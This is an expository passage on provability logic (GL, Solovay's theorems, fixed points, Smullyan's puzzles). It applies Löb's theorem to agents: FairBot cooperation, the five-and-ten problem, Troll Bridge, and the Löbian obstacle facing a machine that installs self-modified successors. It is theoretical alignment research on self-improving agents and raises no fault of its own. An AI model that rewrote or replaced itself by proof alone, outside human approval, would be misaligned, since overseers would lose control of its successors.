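We can turn a formula of GL into a sentence of T by putting sentences of T for its letters and reading □ as "provable in T". If GL proves the formula, T proves every sentence we get this way, because T meets the Löb conditions and can prove Löb's theorem about itself. In 1976, Robert Solovay proved the converse, that GL proves the formula if T proves every such sentence. If GL does not prove a formula, the formula is false at some world of a finite model. Solovay showed how to construct arithmetical sentences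 that imitate the worlds of that model, so that T does not prove the corresponding sentence.

The formula □p ∨ □¬p, "I either prove p or refute it", is false at a world that sees two others, one where p is true and one where p is false. Solovay's theorem turns this small model into an arithmetical sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. This does not imply that every sentence about water is undecided, because a formula is not a law if it fails for even one choice of p.

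The theorem holds for Peano arithmetic and many other theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough that T contains a moderate amount of arithmetic and never proves that a number with some easily checked property exists when there is none. Our consistent but unsound theory, Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, fails this condition. It proves □⊥ about itself, which GL does not prove, so GL leaves out one of the theory's laws.

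Solovay's second theorem identifies the laws that are *true* of the machine, whether or not the machine can prove them. If T is sound, these are the theorems of a logic called GLS or G\*. Its axioms are all theorems of GL and every soundness statement □φ → φ, and its only rule is to infer B from A and A → B. It can't include necessitation, because applying that rule to □⊥ → ⊥ would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), then □⊥ by Löb's axiom, and then ⊥.

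Solovay also reduced GLS to GL. A formula is a theorem of GLS exactly when GL can derive it from the soundness statements □B → B for all its parts of the form □B. For example, ¬□¬□⊥, which means "I cannot prove my own consistency", is a theorem of GLS. GL derives □⊥ from □¬□⊥, and the soundness statement □⊥ → ⊥ then gives a contradiction. Without that soundness statement, GL proves only that ¬□¬□⊥ holds if the machine is consistent.

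| Formula | Meaning for the machine | GL | GLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| □p → □□p | If I prove p, I prove that I prove it | yes | yes |
| □¬□p → □⊥ | If I prove that I never prove p, I am inconsistent | yes | yes |
| ¬□⊥ | I am consistent | no | yes |
| □p → p | If I prove p, p is true | no | yes |
| □□p → □p | If I prove that I prove p, I do prove p | no | yes |
| ¬□p → □¬□p | If I do not prove p, I prove that I do not | no | no |

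The fifth row matters for planning. Suppose the reservoir machine proves today that a proof of "lowering is safe" exists, without constructing one. If T is sound, the proof does exist. But the machine cannot prove the row's general principle, because a world that sees only a dead end where p is false is a counterexample. *Forever Undecided* calls a reasoner "stable" if it believes p whenever it believes that it believes p, and shows that a consistent, stable reasoner for which Löb's theorem holds can never know that it is stable. The logics S5 and KD45 assume the principle in the last row. For this machine that principle is false as well as unprovable, as putting ⊥ for p shows.

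GL has no words for "every" or "some", so it cannot express a law about all future seasons. V. A. Vardanyan proved in 1986 that once these words are added, no program can list exactly the laws of provability. Those laws do not include the principle "if, for each x, I prove A(x), then I prove that A holds for every x". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample "x does not code a proof of ⊥". The machine proves this for each number separately, but to prove the general statement it would have to prove its own consistency.

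### Solving self-referential sentences

The diagonal lemma gives us sentences that satisfy equivalences such as p ↔ ¬□p, but not a way to describe them without self-reference. The *fixed-point theorem*, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, provides one. Let A(p) be a formula in which every p is inside a box. Then there is a formula H, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves H ↔ A(H). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives a stronger version, which implies that if T proves p ↔ A(p) for some sentence p, it also proves p ↔ H, so it makes no difference how we constructed p.

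There is only one solution because, if every p is inside a box, its truth at a world depends only on the worlds that this world sees, so we can start at the dead ends and work back. For example, suppose p ↔ ¬□p, and the worlds are numbered in a chain so that each sees all those with smaller numbers. World 0 sees no worlds, so □p is true there and p is false. Every later world sees world 0, so □p is false there and p is true. Thus p has the same value as ¬□⊥ at every world. This procedure breaks down without the condition about boxes, since p ↔ p holds whatever value p has, and p ↔ ¬p cannot hold at all.

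When p occurs only inside one box, we can find H quickly. We replace the whole boxed part with ⊤, which stands for any logical truth, and simplify. Then we put the result in place of p in the original formula.

For **p ↔ ¬□p**, replacing □p with ⊤ gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥. Substituting ⊥ for p in ¬□p then gives ¬□⊥. To check that this is a solution, we need ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, or equivalently □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left side implies the right because an absurdity implies everything, and the right implies the left by line 3 of the second derivation above. Gödel's sentence is therefore equivalent to "I am consistent". The machine can prove this equivalence, and with it "if I am consistent, I cannot prove that I am".

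For **p ↔ □p**, replacing □p with ⊤ gives ⊤, and substituting ⊤ for p in □p gives □⊤. GL proves ⊤, and by necessitation it proves □⊤, so the solution is ⊤. The machine therefore proves the sentence that asserts its own provability, which is Löb's answer to Henkin's question. All such sentences are equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2, so the machine learns nothing about itself by proving them.

**p ↔ □¬p.** This sentence asserts that the machine can refute it. Replacing □¬p with ⊤ gives ⊤, and substituting ⊤ for p in □¬p gives □¬⊤, which is □⊥. The check is again □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. A sentence that asserts its own refutability is therefore equivalent to "I am inconsistent". A sound machine does not prove this sentence, because it is false, and does not refute it, because that would prove the machine's own consistency, which it cannot do.

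**p ↔ (□p → q)** defines the sentence ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem, with p for ψ and q for the conclusion. Replacing □p with ⊤ in the right-hand side gives ⊤ → q, or q. Substituting q for p in □p → q then gives the solution □q → q, the soundness statement for q. To check this solution, we need □q ↔ □(□q → q). The right-to-left direction is Löb's axiom, and the left-to-right direction holds because q implies □q → q. So if q is "lowering is safe", the sentence "if this sentence is provable, lowering is safe" is equivalent to "if I prove that lowering is safe, it is safe". The machine can prove either one only if it can prove that lowering is safe.

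None of the four solutions refers to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, in this sense, the theorem shows that self-reference is not really necessary. The drawback for the designer is that if a machine obeys the laws of GL, removing the diagonal lemma from its language changes nothing, because □q → q already plays the role of the self-referential sentence.

### Smullyan's reasoners

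Smullyan (1986), in *Logicians who reason about themselves*, presented the same logic as a theory of idealised reasoners, and developed it a year later in *Forever Undecided*. He arranged the reasoners by how much they know about their own beliefs:

- **Type 1** believes every logical truth, and believes q whenever it believes both p and p → q.
- **Type 1\*** also believes □p → □q whenever it believes p → q.
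- **Type 2** is of type 1 and believes distribution for all p and q.
- **Type 3** is of type 2 and believes □p whenever it believes p.
- **Type 4** is of type 3 and believes □p → □□p for every p.
- **Type G** is of type 4 and believes □(□p → p) → □p for every p.

A *modest* reasoner believes □p → p only if it believes p. A reasoner of type G is a type 4 reasoner that believes it is modest. *Forever Undecided* proves that a type 4 reasoner with any one of these properties has all three: it is modest, it believes it is modest, and for every q there is a sentence p such that it believes p ↔ (□p → q). The reservoir machine is of type G because T contains Peano arithmetic.

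As a reasoner's self-knowledge grows, weaker forms of self-trust can lead it into false or inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a reasoner accepts some equivalence p ↔ ¬□p. If it is of type 1 and believes that all its beliefs are true, it will believe p and also believe that it does not believe p. Smullyan calls this condition "peculiar". It involves a false belief but not yet a contradiction. A reasoner of type 1\* becomes peculiar merely by believing that it never will be. The same belief makes a reasoner of type 3 inconsistent, because it also believes that it believes p. A reasoner of type 4 becomes inconsistent merely by believing that it is consistent.

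Most of the puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and every native is one or the other. In one of them, a type 4 reasoner with rheumatism is considering a visit to the island's sulphur baths. His doctor tells him that the cure is largely psychological, and that it will work if he believes it will. The reasoner trusts the doctor but has no evidence that he will ever believe the cure will work. On the island, a native says to him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

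Let C be "the cure will work" and k "the native is a knight". The reasoner believes □C → C, because of the doctor, and k ↔ (□k → C), because a native's statement is true exactly when the native is a knight. He now reasons as follows:

1. If I come to believe k, I will believe what the native said, □k → C. I will also believe □k, because I notice my own beliefs. So I will believe C. Therefore □k → □C.
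2. By what the doctor said, □C → C. Therefore □k → C.
3. This is just what the native said, so the native is a knight.
4. I now believe that he is a knight, so □k is true. By step 2, the cure will work.

The reasoner ends up believing in the cure, and if the doctor was right, the cure works. The island's rules need not be true, as long as the reasoner believes them. These steps are the proof of Löb's theorem with k in place of ψ. The native's apparently unhelpful remark was enough because, by our fourth equivalence, k is equivalent to □C → C, which is what the doctor had already said. A reasoner that can form its own self-referential sentences doesn't need the native and will believe in the cure as soon as the doctor has spoken.

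The doctor's claim is plausible because a patient's belief can affect his health. A proof inside the reservoir machine doesn't affect the water, so if an engineer gave the machine a similar assurance about lowering the water, it would produce the belief without making it true.

We can solve some of the other puzzles in *Forever Undecided* without following the reasoner's thoughts. In one, a reasoner of type G wants to know if a native is married. Instead of answering, the native predicts that the reasoner will come to believe that he is a knight or he is married. With m for "he is married", this gives k ↔ □(k ∨ m). We replace □(k ∨ m) with ⊤, then substitute that ⊤ for k in the right-hand side, which gives □(⊤ ∨ m). GL proves this, so the reasoner will believe that the native is a knight but learn nothing about whether he is married.

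### Marchal's interview with the Löbian machine

Marchal's "Löbian machine" is this same reasoner. In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, he "interviews" it by checking whether GL, which he calls G, proves a formula. GLS, which he calls G\*, gives the laws that are true of the machine. He is most interested in the formulas that G\* proves and G does not, such as ¬□⊥.

He then defines knowledge as true belief, a definition that Plato discusses in the *Theaetetus*. The machine knows p when "□p and p" holds. A sound machine knows exactly the sentences it proves, and G\* proves that □p is equivalent to "□p and p". The machine cannot prove this equivalence in general, because it would then have the soundness schema. But it can prove that whatever it knows in this sense is true, since "□p and p" implies p.

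This is consistent with Montague's result that knowledge with such a principle leads to contradiction, because Montague's argument needs a single formula that means "sentence number x is known". By Tarski's theorem, no formula of T's language expresses truth for all of T's sentences, so none expresses "provable and true" either. The machine can write "□p and p" for each sentence separately, but the diagonal lemma needs a single formula that covers them all. An island puzzle in *Forever Undecided* illustrates the same point. If the island's rules hold and a reasoner of type 1 believes them, no native can tell him, "You will never correctly believe that I am a knight." The reasoner would correctly conclude that the native is a knight, which would make the statement false.

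All of this is standard logic. By about 1980, other logicians had worked out the laws of "□p and p", which form a logic called S4Grz. Marchal's own argument starts by assuming that a person could survive having their brain replaced by a suitable computer. He uses thought experiments about copying such a person to argue that the physical world is not fundamental and that its laws must come from statistics over all the computations that could support a given experience. He then proposes "p is provable and consistent" as a formal counterpart of observation, restricts p to sentences that a search would eventually confirm if they were true, and compares the resulting laws with quantum logic, a logic for statements about quantum measurements. There are also truths that the machine cannot prove, and he interprets some of these as its sensations.

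Neither GL nor Solovay's theorems support these claims. They are about which sentences a formal theory proves, and remain true whether or not a mind can run on a computer. Even a close match with quantum logic would not show that physics comes from arithmetic, because unrelated subjects can obey the same laws. For example, GL describes both proofs in Peano arithmetic and the beliefs of a family with a first generation.

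The comparison with sensations is also flawed because the machine's unprovable truths are not private, whereas people often describe a sensation as something only the person who has it can know directly. ¬□⊥ is an ordinary sentence about numbers, which the machine can write down and a stronger theory can prove.

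## Proofs about its own actions, including actions it never takes

A proof inside the reservoir machine can affect what the machine does, although it has no effect on the water. If the machine opens a gate whenever it proves a certain sentence, the existence of a proof determines whether the gate opens. The machine can then prove some soundness statements about its own actions by examining its program, and from these it can use Löb's theorem to prove that it takes the action. Whether this is useful or harmful depends on which sentence the designer programmed it to look for.

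### Two programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect, although both would do better if they cooperated.

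The prediction changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. For example, a program might cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies get 2 points each, but adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

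It is less obvious what two FairBots do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates". Peano arithmetic proves:

1. □B → A and □A → B, from the two programs
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both yields a proof of each
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2
4. A and B, by Löb's theorem from line 3

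Each FairBot finds the proof it searches for, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. Line 3 is a soundness statement, but it is provable in Peano arithmetic from the two programs, without the assumption that Peano arithmetic's own proofs are reliable.

The argument does not compare the programs' code, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages. They can even use different theories, provided that both contain the proof above. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which two FairBots cooperate although one uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and the other uses a theory with the opposite axiom.

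Löb's theorem does not in itself favour cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies CupodBot, which defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. If we replace "cooperates" with "defects" in A and B, the same four lines prove that two CupodBots defect against each other. They get 1 point each, even though they cooperate by default. Two FairBots, which defect by default, get 2 each.

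### Limiting the length of proofs

FairBot may have to search infinitely many proofs, so no computer can run it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a version that only considers proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do against each other when k is very large. All of them either wrongly guessed that both copies would find no proof and defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

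Write □[n]φ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a formula about a number k. Critch's bounded Löb theorem states that if T proves

□[f(k)]p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then there is a threshold K such that T proves p(k) for every k above K. For two copies of the limited FairBot, f(k) is k and p(k) is "the copies with limit k cooperate". The theorem assumes that:

- T can represent every computable function.
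- T can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- Proofs can introduce abbreviations.
- If a sentence has a proof of n characters, T can prove that fact in at most E(n) characters, for some computable function E. T can also prove this general claim about itself.
- f is computable and eventually exceeds every multiple of E(c log k), for any constant c.

The proof follows the ten lines we used for Löb's theorem, with a length limit on each box. It avoids an endless regress because T proves the counterpart of ψ once for all large k, in a proof whose length does not depend on k. The result for a particular k follows by substituting k into the last line, which takes about log k characters. Verifying the resulting proof takes about E(log k) characters. When k is large enough, all of this fits within the limit.

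Critch did not calculate E for a particular system. He thought it reasonable to expect that E(n) would be proportional to n in practical theorem provers, and he, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell assumed this in a 2022 paper. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove that E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16 in a specific system, Peano arithmetic with two constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". This weaker bound is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs whose length is at most some power of log k, and any power of log k is less than k when k is large enough. They also do without abbreviations. They checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of their formalisation are for the bound on E(n) alone.

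Neither version specifies how large k must be. Even if we ignore all constants, the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays above k until k exceeds 10³², so the new bound does not guarantee cooperation for any search that a computer could carry out. The true threshold may be much lower. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists calculating this threshold for a specific system as an open problem.

A length limit causes more trouble when a program has to prove that another program's search fails. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects. To prove that FairBot would defect against such a program, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot would find no proof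 of cooperation. No consistent theory can prove that one of its own unlimited searches will fail, so PrudentBot does this proof in a stronger theory, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It then cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

When a proof search has a length limit, T can prove that the search fails by checking every proof up to that length, but the resulting proof may be far longer than the limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof cannot always fit within the limit. They consider a program that looks for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If T is sound, the program finds no such proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the program defects, but T cannot prove this in k characters.

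Because of this, nobody knows what two length-limited PrudentBots do. They both cooperate if the proof they need fits within the limit, and both defect otherwise. Showing that it fits would settle an open question in logic: whether T can prove, in about n characters, that no proof of up to n characters ends in a contradiction.

### The five-and-ten problem

FairBot benefits from a proof that makes its own conclusion true. The same mechanism can make an agent choose the worse of two options, even if it knows exactly what each is worth.

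Suppose an agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars. Its theory T contains a description of the agent's program and of the payoffs. The designer gives it the following rule:

*Take 5 if T proves that taking 5 yields x and taking 10 yields y, for some x larger than y. Otherwise, take 10.*

This rule seems safe, since 10 is more than 5. But the agent interprets "taking 10 yields y" as the implication "if I take 10, I get y". Let φ be the sentence "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". T can reason as follows:

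1. Suppose T proves φ. Then the agent takes 5, because of its rule.
2. It gets 5, so "if I take 5, I get 5" is true.
3. It does not take 10, so "if I take 10, I get 0" is also true. In classical logic, an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false.
4. Therefore, if T proves φ, φ is true. This is □φ → φ.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ.

The agent finds this proof and takes 5. Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* calls proofs like this *spurious*. The proof leads the agent to reject an action, but it is correct only because the agent rejects that action.

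T has not proved anything false. It also proves from the payoffs that "if I take 10, I get 10", and the two implications together imply that the agent does not take 10, which is true. Limiting the length of proofs does not solve the problem either, because Critch's theorem can replace Löb's in line 5 once the limit is large enough.

Critch, Dennis and Russell made a similar mistake in their 2022 paper. They described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues used the bounded Löb theorem to prove that DIMCID defects against every opponent when its proof-search limit is large enough. If DIMCID finds a proof of the implication, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the implication is true, whatever the opponent does.

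### Why implication is the wrong tool

Suppose the reservoir machine has an emergency gate that it has never opened in 98 seasons. Before deciding whether to open it, the machine should work out whether the valley would flood if it did. Its records contain no earlier case, so it has to rely on its theory. But if T proves that the machine will not open the gate in season 99, T also proves both of these sentences:

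- If I open the gate in season 99, the valley floods.
- If I open the gate in season 99, the valley does not flood.

Both implications are true, but neither helps the machine decide. The designer wanted to know how the water would behave if the gate were open, whatever the machine actually chooses. That requires keeping the facts about water and gates while setting aside the facts about the machine's choice. But provable implication uses everything in T, including the program that makes the choice.

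An engineer can compare a suspicious implication about an action with what happened last time only if the machine has taken that action before. A spurious proof stops the machine from taking the action, so there is never a record that could correct the proof.

An agent can avoid the five-and-ten problem by taking the action with the highest payoff it can prove. T proves "if I take 10, I get 10" directly from the payoffs, so this agent takes 10. This works only if T can prove a good outcome for the better action, which is often difficult for an action nobody has tried.

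Another remedy is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. Suppose our agent first checks for a proof that it will not take 10, then for a proof that it will not take 5, and only then applies its original rule. If T proved φ, it would also prove that the agent does not take 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take 10 and get 10, so φ would be false. This argument can be carried out in T, so T would also prove that φ is false, which is a contradiction. A consistent T therefore does not prove φ.

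The chicken rule ensures that a consistent T never proves in advance that the machine won't take a particular action, so T cannot prove an implication about that action merely by disproving its "if" part. The rule does not require the machine to take every action. It can be dangerous if T is inconsistent, because T then proves that the machine will not open the emergency gate, and the rule makes the machine open it.

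### Troll Bridge

Demski's essay describes a problem in which neither remedy helps. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or go through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the basic version means that T is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, the stream is worth 0 and being blown up is worth −10.

In its simplest form, the agent crosses if T proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise takes the stream. Let X be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". T can reason as follows:

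1. Suppose T proves X, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if T proves that crossing yields 10, so T proves this as well as X.
3. Crossing cannot yield both 10 and −10, so T proves that the agent does not cross.
4. T can also verify that the agent's search succeeded, so T proves that the agent crosses.
5. T is therefore inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
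6. So if T proves X, X is true. This is □X → X.
7. By Löb's theorem, T proves X.

A consistent agent takes the stream, although the troll would only have blown up the bridge if T were inconsistent.

The chicken rule was meant to prevent proofs that the agent will not act, but T has no such proof here. The fixed-point method for GL, applied to this agent's program, shows that "I cross" is equivalent to "T is inconsistent". A proof that the agent does not cross would therefore be a proof that T is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. T proves that crossing leads to disaster but does not settle whether the agent will cross.

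*Troll Bridge* objects to the agent's reason for taking the stream. The agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it tried to cross, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. The paper does not criticise the choice itself, because crossing is safe only if T is consistent, and an agent that acts on proof alone cannot establish this.

One reader replied that the reasoning seems sane: if I cross, I must have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, so I should not cross. Demski answered that a chess player considering a move has to work out its consequences without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player may reject a good move as mad when it looks mad only because the player always rejects it.

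Each is right about a different question. X is true of this agent, because its program would make it cross only if T were inconsistent. But X describes what we could infer from seeing the agent cross, whereas the agent needs to know what it would get by crossing.

### Probabilities and experiments

Demski shows that an agent that weighs risks can also fail to cross, even if it thinks T is probably consistent. In his probabilistic version, the agent assigns probability 0 to every sentence that T refutes. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, which is a form of the chicken rule. If it assigns probability 0 to not crossing, it does not cross. Otherwise it chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, and takes the stream if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

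Suppose again that T proves X. The agent is then certain that crossing would yield −10, so expected payoff gives it no reason to cross. If it crosses anyway, it must be because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if T proves X, then X is true, and by Löb's theorem T proves X.

The agent now refuses to cross, however unlikely it thinks T is to be inconsistent. It would still refuse if an explosion lost it only 0.000001 points and a safe crossing gained it 10. This is harder to defend than the behaviour of the agent that relies only on proof, because this agent is meant to compare probabilities and payoffs.

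The argument assumes that the agent already respects every proof in T, but a real agent might cross before it finds the proof of X. According to *Troll Bridge*, the argument still holds if the agent respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. If the agent's search has a fixed limit, the designer would also have to check the conditions of the bounded theorem.

The agent could also cross at random now and then to see what happens. But Demski doesn't count experimenting as a good reason to cross, so the troll punishes it too. If T proves X, the agent crosses only when it is experimenting or using the chicken rule, and the troll blows it up in both cases. Löb's theorem then applies as before. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that a learning agent that assigns probabilities to sentences it has not yet proved may cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds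 the argument.

Simple trial-and-error learners do not have this problem, because only an agent that reasons about its own program becomes certain of disaster without having seen one. A learner that starts with a high enough expectation for crossing will cross, get 10 points and continue. If it starts with a low expectation and every experiment goes badly, it may never cross, but then it is responding to what happened to it.

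A reservoir designer is unlikely to face a troll that inspects an agent's reasons, so the problem is mainly a test for theories of what "if I did this" means. *Troll Bridge* concludes that no good solution is available. Agents that use the chicken rule fail on Troll Bridge, but dropping the rule exposes them to spurious proofs, which are much more common. Demski suggests that we may need a full theory of what would follow if a logically determined fact were different, or may have to accept that some agents will fail this test.

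### Considering only what an action causes

Demski compares Troll Bridge to a standard problem in decision theory, the *smoking lesion*. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Casper (2020) explains in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that *evidential* decision theory treats the choice to smoke as evidence of having the lesion and therefore recommends not smoking. *Causal* decision theory considers only what smoking would cause, so it recommends smoking if the agent enjoys it. The agent at the bridge reasons evidentially, treating its own crossing as evidence that T is inconsistent.

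This suggests having the agent consider only what its action would cause. Crossing a bridge does not cause an inconsistency in arithmetic, so the agent could estimate the probability that T is already inconsistent and compare the risks. The reservoir machine could use a model of the water that takes the position of its emergency gate as an input and leaves out its own program. It would then have no proof about its choice from which to derive a spurious implication. This is a sensible solution for a gate that affects only water.

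Causal reasoning works less well when the result depends on the agent's program as well as its action. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same time. Neither answer can affect the other, so causal reasoning suggests that one of them could switch to defecting and get 3 points instead of 2. But each FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so switching could not earn the 3 points.

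The reservoir machine's designer faces the same difficulty if another controller decides how much water to release by proving what the machine will do. A model that omits the machine's program will predict the water correctly but may be wrong about the other controller.

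## Trusting a successor by proof

The reservoir machine may install the other controller itself. This successor, such as a faster version of its program or a second machine that takes over next season, will face water levels that nobody has worked through in advance. The machine cannot check each of the successor's decisions beforehand, so it has to judge how the successor makes them. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call an agent that approves successors built much like itself a *tiling agent*, because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward design for such an agent cannot approve these successors.

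### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the machine follows this rule:

*Take an action only if T proves that it serves the goal.*

The machine's goal is to keep the valley dry, and S(a) stands for "action a keeps the valley dry". If the machine finds no proof of S(a) for any action a, it leaves the gates and pumps alone, which we assume T proves safe. We also assume that S(a) comes from a sensible model of the water, so the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem do not arise.

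The machine now considers installing a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The argument for doing so looks short:

1. If the successor takes action a, then □S(a), from its program.
2. If □S(a), then S(a).
3. So if the successor takes action a, then S(a).
4. This holds for every action, and doing nothing is safe, so installing the successor keeps the valley dry.

Line 2 is a soundness statement. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only for actions that T already proves safe, but the argument requires it for every action the successor might take. This problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, stops the argument at line 1, so the machine does not install the successor.

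If T is consistent, it cannot prove line 3 at all. Suppose the successor opens the emergency gate whenever T proves that this is safe, and T already proves that opening the gate would flood the valley. If T proved line 3, it would also prove that the successor never opens the gate, and therefore that T never proves opening it safe. But we saw that a machine that proves it will never prove a particular sentence is inconsistent. So a consistent machine cannot even prove that its successor will avoid this one obvious mistake.

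The machine could avoid line 2 by predicting and checking every action the successor will take. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out, because a successor whose every action the machine can predict is no cleverer than the machine. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

The designer already trusts T, and so could try to avoid this obstacle by giving the machine permission to install successors that use T. But the designer would have to specify which programs the permission covers. If it covers only exact copies, any change to the code disqualifies a successor. If it covers every program that acts only on T's proofs, the designer has to be sure in advance that all such programs are safe. The permission also gives the machine no way to judge a design that the designer did not foresee, which is where its own reasoning would be most useful.

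Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that little is missing from the machine's argument. Their agent has a default action and a suggester, a component they do not fully trust. The suggester proposes another action, with a proof that its expected payoff is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes the proposed action. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. The agent could use the same argument to approve a successor of the same design if the successor's default is at least as good as its own and T proves the soundness statements for the successor's theory.

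If both use T, then by Löb's theorem this last condition requires T to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default. This is absurd, because it would make the default the worst action available.

Fallenstein and Soares admit that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They defend the model because logic is well suited to program code, and they expect a self-improving system to use logic when it needs very high confidence in a new version of itself. This defense applies to the reservoir machine because its successor is a program, even though the water is part of the physical world.

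### Successors with weaker theories

Line 2 is harmless if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let T0 be a sound theory. Let T1 be T0 plus, for every formula φ(x), the axiom "for every number n, if T0 proves φ(n), then φ(n)". Let T2 be T1 plus the corresponding axioms for T1. All three theories are sound, because the added axioms are true.

A machine that uses T2 can install a successor that uses T1, because line 2 now follows from an axiom. That successor can install a machine that uses T0 for the same reason. The T2 machine does not have to check this later handover separately, because installing a machine is one of the actions for which the T1 machine needs a proof. The T0 machine can still run the pumps, but it has no soundness axioms to let it approve another T0 machine. Three theories therefore allow two handovers. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with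 T7 and can rewrite itself seven times.

Starting with an infinite sequence of theories does not help. A theory with soundness axioms for all of T0, T1, T2 and so on can approve a successor that uses any one of them. But the successor has to use a particular one, say T1000, and then has 1000 handovers left. Mathematicians can define longer sequences of theories, indexed by numbers called ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the handovers still run out.

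Each handover also loses some theorems. In the *hydra game*, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones by a fixed rule, and the player eventually wins with any strategy. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. If we add the soundness axioms for Peano arithmetic, the larger theory can prove the general statement, but a successor without those axioms cannot. The larger theory succeeds because it can show that Peano arithmetic has a proof for every height and that these proofs are right.

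### Sequences without an end

We could instead try to make each theory prove the soundness of the next one. Suppose T0 has soundness axioms for T1, T1 has them for T2, and so on forever, with all the theories following the same template. For any φ that does not mention the numbering, T0 proves:

1. □₀φ → □₁φ, because adding 1 to every index turns a proof in T0 into a proof in T1
2. □₁φ → φ, from the soundness axioms for T1
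3. □₀φ → φ, from lines 1 and 2
4. φ, by Löb's theorem

T0 therefore proves every such sentence, including ⊥.

The 2013 draft blocks line 1 by adding a condition to the axioms. Tn's soundness axiom for the next theory applies only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets. If ZF is consistent, Tn can prove that this condition holds by checking the single number n, so it still proves the required soundness statements. But to add 1 to every index in an arbitrary proof, T0 would have to prove that the condition holds for every number. That amounts to proving ZF consistent, which T0 is too weak to do.

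The argument that T0 is consistent uses a somewhat stronger theory with an extra symbol for truth in T. Suppose T0 proved a contradiction. The stronger theory could then prove that this proof has a first false line, which must be one of the new axioms. That axiom can be false only if its condition holds and T1 has also proved something false. The same reasoning applies to T1, T2 and all the others, so the stronger theory could prove that the condition holds for every number, and therefore that ZF is consistent. But like ZF itself, it is too weak to prove this, so T0 must be consistent.

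This allows an endless series of successors, but each of them accepts a false statement. T0 proves that if the condition held for every number, the four lines above would make T0 inconsistent. From this, T0 proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. A machine that uses T0 is therefore consistent but unsound.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a later result by Fallenstein in which all the theories are sound. Each theory proves the soundness statements of the next, but only for statements of the form "for every number m, ψ(m)", where a computation can settle each case of ψ. "The valley is dry on day m, for every m" has this form if the machine's model of the water is computable, but "The spare pump will start one day" does not, because no finite number of failed attempts refutes it.

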